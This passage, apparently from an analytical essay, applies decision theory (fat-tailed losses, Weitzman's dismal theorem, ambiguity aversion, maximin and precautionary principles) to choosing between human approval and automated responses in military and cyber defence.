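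Lewis Fry Richardson had noticed decades earlier that if one plots the number of wars against their death tolls on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, as they would for a Pareto distribution, also called a power law. The slope of the line gives the exponent, which the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman found to be 0.41 for wars between states. Standley and colleagues found 0.70 when they added civil wars. Both exponents are below 1, so the average death toll under the fitted distribution is infinite.

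The likelihood-ratio rule fails when the average loss from a missed attack is infinite. The rule divides the loss from a wrongful response by the loss from a missed attack, so the threshold drops to zero, and under the rule the defender should respond to any alarm, however weak. The power law is still a valid probability distribution, since its probabilities add up to 1 and only its mean is infinite. Standley and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it invalid, but they are right that it cannot be used in this test.

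They turned to the log-gamma distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a curve skewed towards high values. They also counted each country's dead separately, because a few wars with large alliances were distorting the figures. The log-gamma distribution has a finite average and fitted well, except for countries that had been attacked and won. Their losses fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows an ordinary bell curve. A defender can't make much use of that exception because nobody knows in advance who will win.

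The new distribution makes the sums possible, but the largest wars still dominate them. In the fitted model for NATO countries, wars that kill 1 to 10 million people account for about 12,000 expected deaths a year, those that kill 10 to 100 million for 23,000, and those that kill 100 million to a billion for 35,000. The database has no wars in the last two ranges, so the two largest contributions come from a part of the curve that has no data.

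Standley and colleagues conclude that acting on a warning is justified only if the detection system can put an upper limit on the deaths to come. Their example is launching bombers, which commanders can recall if the alarm is false. If the scale of retaliation is unlimited, no achievable false-alarm rate is low enough to justify the launch. But if satellites confirm that only ten missiles are coming, and each can kill at most a million people, launching can be rational because the possible deaths are limited.

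Single attacks seem to be less extreme than whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents, in the terms used here, of 0.5 to 0.7 for entire wars and around 1.5 for individual events within a war, the latter high enough to give a finite average. A missed attack might therefore cause a fairly predictable loss if it stays a single attack, but an unpredictable one if it grows into a war. This evidence about deaths in war may not carry over to cyberattacks. But a defender who allows for a fat tail on malfunctions while keeping the loss from an attack fixed at 100 biases the comparison toward human approval.

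### Why automated failures may have fatter tails

Machines are likely to cause worse extreme losses for two reasons. Copies of a mass-produced system are identical, so whatever makes one fail can make all of them fail. Such a system also acts so quickly that it may do a great deal of damage before anyone understands what is happening.

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its protective software that crashed customers' Windows computers. Microsoft, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to companies that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off air and some people could not reach healthcare or their banks.

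CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) reports that a bug in the company's automatic checking program let the faulty file pass. The file was a kind of update that CrowdStrike sends out quickly to keep up with new methods of attack. The company trusted the check partly because four earlier files of the same kind had worked. It handled ordinary new versions of its software more cautiously, testing them at length and releasing them in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes and later promised to release fast updates in stages too.

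The company had skipped the staged release to save time, and any defender worried about fast attacks has the same reason to skip it. Still, people wrote the file and chose to send it, so this was a failure of a widely installed defence rather than of a machine acting on its own judgement. We also cannot tell from one incident how often such failures happen or how large they usually are.

People can also fail together. After the attack on the Stark, every American captain in the Gulf received the same revised rules of engagement. Nor does human judgement keep losses small, since human leaders made the decisions behind the wars in the Correlates of War database, whose losses have tail exponents well below 1. It is plausible that automation makes the tails fatter, but the argument rests more on the mechanism than on any comparison of human and automated records.

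Running the same software on a thousand fully automated bases does not by itself change the expected loss from malfunctions. If all the bases fail together about once in a thousand years, they lose 10 million units at once, which averages 10,000 a year, the same as one separate failure each year. But if the bases failed separately, their operators would learn from a failure nearly every year, whereas with shared software they would probably learn nothing until every base had failed. A joint failure would also cause more than a thousand times the loss of a single one if the bases rely on each other for help, as hospitals do when one of them closes.

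### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid even when the underlying process is well behaved. He asked how much a society would give up today for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future, which depends on how poor it might be by then. In the standard model, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the unit is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. The amount the society would give up today is the average of these values over all possible futures, adjusted for the delay.

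The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and everyone knows how wide the curve is. The chance of an extreme collapse shrinks faster than the value of the extra unit grows, so the average is finite.
2. In practice, people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. The true curve may be much wider than it looks, because the rare events that would reveal this have mostly not happened yet.
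3. Someone who takes this seriously has to average over all the possible widths. The result is no longer a bell curve but a curve with a fat tail. The probability of a fall of size y in the logarithm of consumption shrinks only like 1/y^(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k stands for the strength of earlier knowledge.
4. The value of the extra unit after such a fall grows like e^(ηy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the average is infinite, however large n is.
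5. Weitzman makes the average finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor. The theorem states that as the floor drops toward zero, the average grows without limit.

Enough data would bring the average close to its true value for any given floor, but a low enough floor makes the average as large as one likes, however much data there is.

A similar problem arises in the loss table even without risk aversion. Suppose a defender is 99% sure that the exponent for malfunctions is 1.5, where full automation is clearly the best option, but allows a 1% chance that it is 0.9. At 0.9 the average loss is infinite, and 1% of infinity is still infinity, so full automation's expected loss is infinite. It is finite only if the defender is certain that the exponent is above 1.

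### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought the conditions too special. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that they do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations, and he set out his objections in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus pointed out that a fat tail alone does not make the average infinite. In a simplified version of the model, with a Pareto tail on falls in consumption, the average is infinite only if risk aversion is greater than the exponent plus one. To see how fat the tail is, Nordhaus looked at output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Serious economic disasters were common, but the exponent for the whole set was about 4.2, and even for falls of more than 70% it was about 2.4. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion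 would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. In each of these disasters, the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so the data are useful evidence about national disasters but much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

Nordhaus also argued that scientists can often rule out the most extreme values. Ice-core records suggest an upper limit of about 12°C on how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, are less confident about the top of the range, because the decisive test would need a second Earth to experiment on and studies disagree most about the high values.

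Weitzman's theorem contains no policies, which is the most important objection to using it to choose between options. Someone choosing a policy needs to know how much difference it makes, and this may be small or finite even when the total danger is infinite. If nothing could deflect the very largest asteroids, for example, they should have no effect on how much a government spends on deflecting asteroids. Likewise, a war that is equally likely under all three options in the loss table gives no reason to prefer one of them.

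Weitzman had already replied to the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove, by cutting off the tail or changing the utility function, but argued that this does not solve the real problem. The result is then a large finite number that depends on exactly where the analyst made the cut, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one cutoff over another.

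Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who finds both sides equally credible should not settle in the middle. If one expert says a house needs no fire insurance and another says it needs full cover, nobody would toss a coin, because one mistake would be far worse than the other. Weitzman thought people had been right to worry about the Cuban missile crisis, even though the world came through it unharmed.

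The insurance example works because insurance is cheap and harmless. In the loss table, the defender protects against a catastrophic malfunction by accepting a loss of 100 roughly every five years, and perhaps a much larger one if an attack turns into a war. When both options have fat tails, it isn't obvious which one gives better protection against catastrophe.

Nordhaus and Weitzman did not persuade each other, but their conclusions were closer than their dispute suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Weitzman wanted economists to keep using it but be franker about how fragile the results are.

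### What a cap on losses does

Real losses are limited because a malfunction can't destroy more than exists. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built such a limit into their study of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The death tolls look as though their average is infinite, but the world's population caps them. Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the data to move this cap to infinity, fitted a fat-tailed distribution, and then converted the results back. The resulting average was finite but at least one and a half times the average of the recorded wars, so the historical record understates the danger even when losses are capped.

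The next table shows the average loss per malfunction in the running example for different limits on the loss a single malfunction can cause. Full automation beats human approval as long as this average is below about 16,400.

| Most a malfunction can cost | a = 1.1 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 10,900 |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 7,900 | 24,100 |
| 10 million | 7,000 | 10,200 | 50,500 |
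| 1 billion | 8,500 | 14,800 | 208,000 |
| No limit | 11,000 | infinite | infinite |

At an exponent of 1, the average loss without a cap is infinite, but only because it includes losses too large ever to happen. With any of the caps shown, full automation is the better choice. A cap of 1 million also lowers the break-even exponent from 1.065 to about 0.79, so if a defender is confident of that cap, a small error in the exponent is much less likely to make full automation the wrong choice.

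At 0.7, the figure for wars, Weitzman's complaint is justified. Full automation is better than human approval with a cap of 100,000 but worse with a cap of 1 million, and a defender may have no good reason to choose one cap over the other. Weitzman's floor on consumption has the same problem, since lowering it from 1% of today's level to 0.1% raises the value of an extra unit at the floor from 10,000 to 1 million.

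Weitzman allowed an exception only when the total damage is known beforehand to be limited. Assuming a cap does not provide that knowledge, but an engineer can sometimes create it by restricting what the system can do. Under limited automation, a malfunction causes a loss of 60 because the system cannot do anything worse. If that restriction is physical, as with a gun that cannot turn toward the shipping lane, the defender does not need to estimate the exponent.

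### Two options with infinite expected losses

Without a cap on losses, both human approval and full automation may have infinite expected losses, the first because of wars that begin with a missed attack and the second because of malfunctions. The expected-loss rule then cannot rank them. It can't even show that a new sensor that halves the chance of a malfunction is an improvement, because the expected loss would still be infinite.

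The defender can deal with the sensor by comparing each option's chance of exceeding each level of loss. If one option is less likely than another to lose more than any given amount, whether 1,000 or a million, the defender should choose it, whatever the averages are. This settles easy cases, but in many pairs one option will be more likely to produce moderate losses and the other more likely to produce enormous ones.

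Another approach is to choose the option that is less likely to produce losses above any sufficiently high level. This can give silly answers. Suppose the damage from a missed attack has a minimum of 30 and an exponent of 0.7, which makes a typical attack cost about 80. Full automation stops every attack, but the damage from its malfunctions has a minimum of 1,000 and an exponent of 0.6. The lower exponent eventually makes full automation more dangerous, but only for losses above about two million billion units. For any level between 1,000 and that point, human approval is more likely to produce a loss above it, and about 17 times as likely at 1,000. A defender using this rule would still choose human approval, because of losses that could never occur.

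### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Finite losses can cause problems too. Suppose a critic claims there is a one-in-a-trillion chance each year that full automation will set off a chain of events leading to a loss of 20 trillion units. This adds 20 units to automation's expected annual loss and makes it worse than human approval. A supporter of automation can reply with an even larger disaster that a slow human response might allow. The decision then depends on who can imagine the bigger catastrophe. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if a tiny enough chance of a large enough loss can override everything else.

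Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that a government could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility function in Weitzman's model, society should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Hardly anyone would agree to this, but it is hard to say which part of the reasoning to reject.

One reply is to limit how bad any outcome can count as. With bounded utility, expected losses are finite even with a fat tail, and a small enough probability always becomes negligible. But the defender must then treat disasters near the limit as almost equally bad. If the limit is 100,000, a defender should prefer a 99% chance of losing 100 billion to a certain loss of 100,000, because the first then has an expected loss of only 99,000. This is very hard to accept when the losses are lives. The defender also has to decide where to set the limit, and which option comes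 out better may depend on that decision.

The other main reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next day. This matches how people live, and it lets us ignore the critic's one-in-a-trillion story.

With a fat tail, however, the ignored cases can account for most of the expected loss. If malfunction losses have a tail exponent of 1.1, the worst tenth of malfunctions have a combined yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 but account for about four-fifths of the average loss from malfunctions. Leaving them out of the calculation cuts full automation's expected loss from 14.6 to less than 6 and makes full automation rank best of the three options.

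The result also depends on the period over which the defender measures the risk. If the probability of a malfunction is 1 in 1,000 per year, it is well above Buffon's threshold, but the daily probability is less than 3 in a million, which is below it. A commander who renews the decision to automate every morning could therefore ignore the danger each time, even though repeated exposure makes a malfunction almost certain eventually.

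## Ranges of probability and worst-case choice

To calculate an expected loss, the defender must assign one probability to each state, however thin the evidence. Someone who knows only that malfunctions happen between once in a hundred years and once in ten thousand years might prefer to keep the whole range and choose an option that performs acceptably throughout it. Economists have argued for decades about whether this is reasonable, and much of the argument goes back to a thought experiment about two urns of coloured balls.

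### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The proportion is unknown in the first urn, and the second has 50 of each colour. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people say they don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the second urn.

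No single probability can explain both answers. Someone who would rather bet on red from the second urn seems to think the chance of red in the first is below a half. But the same person would also rather bet on black from the second urn, and so seems to think the chance of black in the first is below a half too. These chances can't both be below a half, because they must add up to one.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as its content. Information is ambiguous if it is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. One of Ellsberg's examples is information about an unfamiliar opponent's tactics. Many people accept slightly worse odds to avoid ambiguity, and still choose the second urn for a bet on red when it holds 49 red balls and 51 black.

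Ellsberg collected most of these answers by asking people informally. But many of them, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms they were breaking, kept their choices after seeing the conflict with the standard theory. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call the pattern ubiquitous in the real world. That doesn't make it rational, and many economists treat it as a mistake. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree about this, which seems right, since either position requires giving up something attractive.

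### The least favourable probabilities

The defender can keep every probability that the evidence does not rule out, instead of choosing one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule for choosing with such a set. In terms of losses, the defender works out each option's expected loss under every probability in the set and picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

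The rule is consistent with preferring the second urn. If a player thinks the first urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, the worst-case chance of winning a bet on either colour is 40% there, compared with 50% in the second urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person chooses this way, for some set of probabilities, exactly when the person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. The unusual conditions concern hedging. Suppose a player tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the first urn. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so the toss removes the ambiguity. In the standard theory, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble is a sure thing, because a sure thing can't act as a hedge. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two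 gambles never considers a mixture of them worse than either one.

The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but not which set of probabilities a defender should use. The set is whichever one fits the defender's choices, and two defenders with the same evidence may have different sets.

Suppose the evidence narrows the yearly probability of a fast attack, q, only to between 0.05 and 0.4, and the probability of the malfunction condition, p, only to between 0.0001 and 0.01. The expected losses are 100q for human approval, 1 + 39q + 59p for limited automation, and 2 + 8q + 9,998p for full automation.

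| Option | Lowest expected loss in the range | At the baseline | Highest expected loss in the range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Limited automation | 3.0 | 8.9 | 17.2 |
| Full automation | 3.4 | 13.6 | 105.2 |

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, limited automation comes first, human approval second and full automation a distant third. None of the three expected losses falls when p or q rises, so every option reaches its highest figure at q = 0.4 and p = 0.01. The cautious defender therefore makes the same choice as someone who minimises expected loss and believes those two numbers. (The urns are different, because the worst case for a bet on red is the best case for a bet on black.)

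Limited automation has a lower expected loss than human approval at every point in the range, so a defender who accepts the range can rule out human approval without deciding how cautious to be. Full automation cannot be ruled out this way, because if attacks are as common and malfunctions as rare as the range allows, its expected loss is 6.2 units a year, compared with 16.6 for limited automation.

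### Giving some weight to better cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested counting the best case as well as the worst. Applied to a range of probabilities, each option's score is

w × (highest expected loss) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected loss),

where w is the weight on the worst case. With w at 1, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Human approval scores 5 + 35w and full automation 3.4 + 101.8w, so full automation beats human approval only if w is below about 0.024. Limited automation beats both at any weight, because both of its figures are the lowest.

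Full automation does badly here, although it beat human approval at the baseline by 13.6 to 20, and much of the reason is the shape of the range. The baseline malfunction probability of 0.001 is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, so it lies only 9% of the way from bottom to top. Equal weights on the two ends therefore amount to a malfunction probability of about 0.005, five times the baseline. A single weight also moves the attack and malfunction probabilities together, so a defender can't use it to be pessimistic about attackers and optimistic about software.

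Ellsberg preferred to combine the worst case with a best estimate, weighting the estimate by the person's confidence in it. If the baseline is the best estimate, full automation ranks above human approval only when that confidence is above about 0.91, and limited automation still ranks first.

Ellsberg imagined a critic objecting that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. The cautious person replies that the estimate rests on very little evidence. It might be good enough for a bet in pennies, but when the stakes are high, it makes sense to choose an action whose expected result doesn't depend much on which estimate is right. Limited automation fits this description fairly well, since its expected loss stays between 3 and 17 units across a range where full automation's goes from 3 to 105.

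Ellsberg also noticed that the rule tends to favour familiar practices. The uncertainties of an innovation are easy to see, while people may be confident in current practice because they overlook its dangers. Human approval has this sort of advantage in the loss table, where its loss under the malfunction condition is generously set at 0.

A more recent approach, which Heal and Millner call the smooth ambiguity model, uses every probability in the set. The defender gives each one a weight, works out the expected loss under it, and penalises high expected losses disproportionately. Suppose the attack probability is 0.2 and the defender gives 45% of the weight to a malfunction probability of 0.0001, 45% to 0.001 and 10% to 0.01. Full automation's average expected loss is 18.5, slightly better than human approval's 20. But if the defender squares each expected loss before averaging, full automation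 scores about 1,170, human approval 400 and limited automation about 80. This method lets the defender be cautious without the least favourable probability alone determining the choice, but the defender must choose the weights and the size of the penalty, which may be as hard to justify as a single probability.

### Maximin

If the ranges include every possible probability, each option's highest expected loss is its worst loss. The rule then becomes maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The worst losses are 100 for human approval, 60 for limited automation and 10,000 for full automation, so the defender picks limited automation. According to a passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, Wald thought this kind of rule was generally reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the person choosing does not know them.

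Maximin needs very little information, since the defender only has to rank the outcomes. But it ignores how likely the outcomes are and how much their losses differ. Suppose a malfunction under limited automation caused a loss of 101 instead of 60. A maximin defender would switch to human approval and accept a loss of 100 about every five years to avoid a loss of 101 about once in a thousand. With the ranges used earlier, limited automation would still win easily, by 17.6 to 40.

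Losses in ordinary years matter even less under maximin. If limited automation caused a loss of 59 in every calm year, its expected loss at the baseline would be about 55, nearly three times that of human approval, but maximin would still favour it. That choice is hard to justify when the defender knows that most years are calm. Much of the debate over precautionary principles is about when it is reasonable to ignore likelihoods.

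A defender loses less by assuming the worst if they can stop doing so later. Heal and Millner describe a study by Woodward and Bishop, who applied maximin to climate policy with two scenarios, one of them catastrophic. The best policy was to plan for the catastrophe and change course in 2085 if the milder scenario turned out to be right.

### The price of pessimism

Maximin treats the world as an opponent who sees the defender's choice and then picks the most damaging state. Faulty sensors don't behave like this, and real attackers may know much less than such an opponent. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) tried to measure what a defender loses by overestimating attackers.

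Galinkin and colleagues simulated a network of 50 computers under attack by ransomware. The attacker won by controlling more than 80% of the machines, and the defender won by removing the attacker or holding out for 500 steps. At each step the defender could scan the network, make machines harder to break into, restore a machine to its original state or do nothing. Some of the defender's alerts were false. Both sides were programs that learned by trial and error. One defender trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender could, and the other against an attacker that saw only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, which the researchers consider more realistic.

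Galinkin and colleagues then ran 500 trials of each defender against each kind of attacker. The defender trained against the all-seeing attacker did worse on average. It spent 41.85% of its actions restoring machines, its most expensive action, compared with 33.4% for the other defender, which put more effort into prevention. They conclude that overestimating an attacker leads a defender to overreact to false alarms.

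The result is suggestive, but part of the pessimistic defender's poor performance comes from a failure of training. It settled on a strategy that only made it lose by less, and stopped exploring strategies that could win. Training it for longer made it worse. A defender that had found the best possible strategy against an attacker that could see everything might have done better against weaker attackers too. The defender was also pessimistic about what the attacker knew, not about how likely an attack was. Because an attacker was present in every trial, the experiment does not show how much harm needless restorations would do in a year without attacks. And no action by the defender could cause a disaster, so we can learn little from the experiment about pessimism over self-inflicted failures.

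In a follow-up, *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained defenders against ransomware, against a spy who wanted data from one valuable machine, or against a random alternation of the two. Defenders trained against both kinds of attacker did better on average. Those trained against only one could still cope with the other, but less well. This supports preparing for a mixture of attackers rather than just one, although it doesn't test whether a defender that prepares for just one should choose the worst.

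Later work suggests otherwise. *CyGym* (2025) describes a simulated defence designed to withstand an attacker who makes the best possible response to it. The defence also matched or beat simpler ones when the attacker did something else, a result the paper calls "not self-evident". But the simpler defences were fairly weak: random actions, no action, and a fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets.

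Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, report a stronger counterexample. They gave simulated attackers the ability to flood machines with traffic and to break in by a stealthy method that routine monitoring catches 10% of the time instead of 95%. Defenders that retrained against these attackers improved substantially and remained robust against the original, weaker ones. These defenders had already learned to beat ordinary attackers before they met the harder ones, which may be why they did not get stuck. If so, the penalty that Galinkin and colleagues measured for preparing for the worst is not fixed but depends on how a defender learns.

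All of these results come from simulations. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested an automated defender on two live training networks, restricting it to a fixed set of actions, much like limited automation. But they did not test it against attackers who change their methods after watching the defence, which they call an open problem.

### How wide to draw the range

A defender who uses the worst case in a range has to decide where the range ends, and that decision can change which option the defender chooses. The next table keeps the range for the attack probability at 0.05 to 0.4 and changes only the highest malfunction probability.

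| Highest malfunction probability | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 40 | 17.2 | 105.2 |
| 0.003 | 40 | 16.8 | 35.2 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 16.7 | 15.2 |

Full automation moves from last place to first as the top of the range falls from 0.01 to 0.001. It ranks first in the last row even though limited automation had the lower expected loss at the baseline probability, which is also 0.001. This is because the defender in that row is also pessimistic about attacks, and full automation protects best against them. Assuming the worst therefore does not always lead a defender to choose the more restrained system.

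The top of the range is usually the hardest part to estimate. Barrett and colleagues' wide range for inadvertent nuclear war covered only the middle 90% of their results, so a defender who used the middle 99% would get a higher top figure from the same evidence. An engineer who wants to sell a system can therefore argue for a narrow range, and an opponent for a wide one.

One reply is that a single probability hides the same disagreement without removing it. With a range, people can at least see which conclusions depend on its limits. Robust decision-making takes this further by counting the futures in which an option performs acceptably. The preference for limited automation over human approval hardly depends on the range's limits. As long as the malfunction probability is no more than 0.01, that preference holds whenever attacks come more often than about once in 38 years. But the choice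 between limited and full automation depends on the top of the range, and no rule in this family determines where that should be.

### When new information reverses a plan

Ellsberg described another urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When the prize is the same, most people choose to bet on drawing a black or yellow ball rather than a red or yellow one. The chance of drawing black or yellow is exactly two-thirds, while the chance of drawing red or yellow could be as low as one-third.

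Now suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The player can win only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls, so the worst-case chance of winning is zero. The other bet now wins if the ball is red, which has a worst-case chance of one-third. A player who applies the worst-case rule again will want to switch, and would pay a small fee to do so. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. The player therefore pays for a bet that was available free at the start.

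The same thing can happen to a defender. Suppose the defender uses the range with a top malfunction probability of 0.003 and can choose only human approval or full automation. Beforehand, the defender prefers full automation (35.2) to human approval (40). Then an alarm sounds, and the defender learns that either a fast attack or the malfunction condition has occurred, but not which.

For full automation, the worst case is now that attacks are rare and malfunctions common, because the alarm is then more likely to be false. The chance of a malfunction could be as high as 5.7%, which gives an expected loss of about 575. Human approval loses at most 100, so the defender wants to switch to it just when the automated system was supposed to act. If the year had been calm, human approval would also have been better, by 0 to 2. Either way, the defender wishes they had chosen human approval. Someone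 who minimises expected loss with fixed probabilities never gets into this position.

The defender could fix the plan in advance and not reconsider it, which is easy to arrange with an automated system. This avoids paying to switch, but it means acting on an alarm even when the rule, applied at that moment, would favour waiting. A defender who foresees the change of mind could instead choose human approval from the start, even though its worst-case loss, as judged beforehand, is higher.

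Another solution is to enlarge the set of probabilities until the conflict disappears. In the urn, this means combining every possible chance of "not yellow" with every possible chance of red once yellow is ruled out. The player then prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement. But the larger set includes a chance of red as low as one-ninth, so the plan becomes consistent only if the player ignores the one thing known for certain, that exactly a third of the balls are red.

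These reversals do not occur in every problem. If limited automation is available, the defender prefers it to both other options before and after the alarm, because neither kind of mistake is very large under limited automation. Its worst expected loss is 16.8 before the alarm and about 41 after it.

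## Precautionary principles when every option is dangerous

Worst-case reasoning also has a long history in environmental law. Regulators have often left dangerous substances in use because nobody had proved the danger, and the proof about asbestos came too late to prevent much of the lung disease. Precautionary principles, a family of rules for avoiding this mistake, call for protection against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Most of them work well only if the protection itself is fairly safe. A defender can't count on that, because waiting for a person to decide and letting a machine act may both end in disaster.

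### Three versions of the principle

Writers have proposed many versions of the precautionary principle. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, find three parts in any version that tells people what to do: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Under such a version, people should apply the remedy if the possible damage is bad enough and the evidence for it is strong enough.

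The table sets out three versions this way. The no-excuse version comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The burden-of-proof version comes from the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998. The ban follows a stricter wording that Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, takes from the philosophical literature.

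| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat exists, but without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection |
| Burden of proof | Harm to health or the environment | The proposer has not shown that the activity is safe enough | Hold the activity back until the proposer does |
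| Ban | Catastrophe | There is a scientifically plausible way for it to happen | Phase out the activity or restrict it severely |

The no-excuse version of the precautionary principle only rules out certain arguments, so it doesn't determine which option in the loss table to choose. A supporter of full automation can't dismiss malfunctions just because nobody has seen one, and an opponent can't dismiss fast attacks just because intelligence officers haven't confirmed any.

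Not everyone complies with this version. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews of nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein nevertheless calls this version trivial because he thinks everyone already complies with it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

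Under the burden-of-proof version, anyone who proposes an automated defence must show that it meets an agreed standard of safety. One possible standard is the break-even failure probability, which is about 0.0016 a year for full automation compared with human approval. Showing with 95% confidence that the true probability is lower, just by running the system, would take about 1,800 years without an incident at one base, or 18 years at a hundred independent bases. For limited automation, the break-even probability is 0.19 a year, and about 15 years without an incident at one base would be enough.

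Who bears the burden of proof depends on what people treat as the default. If human approval is the normal practice, the burden falls on those who want to automate. Hegseth's memo to Pentagon leaders in effect shifts it to those who want to wait, who must then prove that waiting is safe.

Full automation could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the ban requires the defender to give it up or restrict it severely. The ban does not help the defender choose between the two options that remain.

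### Gardiner's conditions

To work out when this much caution is reasonable, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) drew on the conditions John Rawls had set for using maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner argued that a core precautionary principle applies when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose anything else. A later version adds that they should count only realistic possibilities.

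Gardiner's main example was climate change. Some predicted outcomes were catastrophic and nobody knew their probabilities, while the estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had shown how small that cost is by pointing out that American incomes would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

Suppose a defender has to choose between human approval and full automation in the original loss table. Maximin favours human approval, with a worst loss of 100 against 10,000. Most of Gardiner's conditions hold reasonably well:

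- **No reliable probabilities.** This is true of the malfunction, but not of the fast attack, which comes about once in five years.
- **Unacceptable outcomes under the alternative.** A malfunction under full automation would be a catastrophe. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, so the defender has to be able to live with a loss of 100.
- **Realistic possibilities only.** Patriot missiles have shot down friendly aircraft, so a malfunction is realistic. A one-in-a-trillion chain of events that a critic has made up is not.

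The condition about gains is the weak point. Requiring human approval loses 90 units of protection in every fast attack, which averages 18 units a year, or about 360 over twenty years. If 100 units represents the loss of a frigate's crew, it would be strange to say that the navy cares little about avoiding such losses.

Gardiner could reply that 90 is small compared with 10,000, since the climate argument also measured the gains against the possible catastrophe. But this compares the sizes of the losses and ignores how often they occur, so a defender could give up almost any amount of everyday protection if the possible disaster were large enough. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more strictly, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. This is more plausible for a nuclear war than for a loss worth exactly a hundred frigates.

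The condition is easier to meet if limited automation is available. The defender then loses only 30 more units in a fast attack than with full automation, and the worst loss falls from 10,000 to 60. But limited automation also has the lowest expected loss, so the defender does not need a special principle to find it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel makes this objection in general terms in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, where several rules that normally disagree give the same answer, and so offer little guidance for harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than one central rule.

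Greg Bognar thinks Gardiner's principle is redundant, because a defender who treats all the states as equally likely and minimises expected loss will reach the same results wherever the principle's conditions hold. The results do match here, since with equal probabilities the expected loss is 33 for human approval and 3,337 for full automation. But the defender has to assume that a malfunction is as likely as a calm year, which they know is false, whereas Gardiner's principle at least doesn't require a made-up probability.

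### A fourth state

So far, we have assumed that only the defender's own system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the attacker could cause one too, with an attack much larger than the fast attack in the original table.

| Option | Calm | Fast attack | Malfunction condition | Overwhelming attack |
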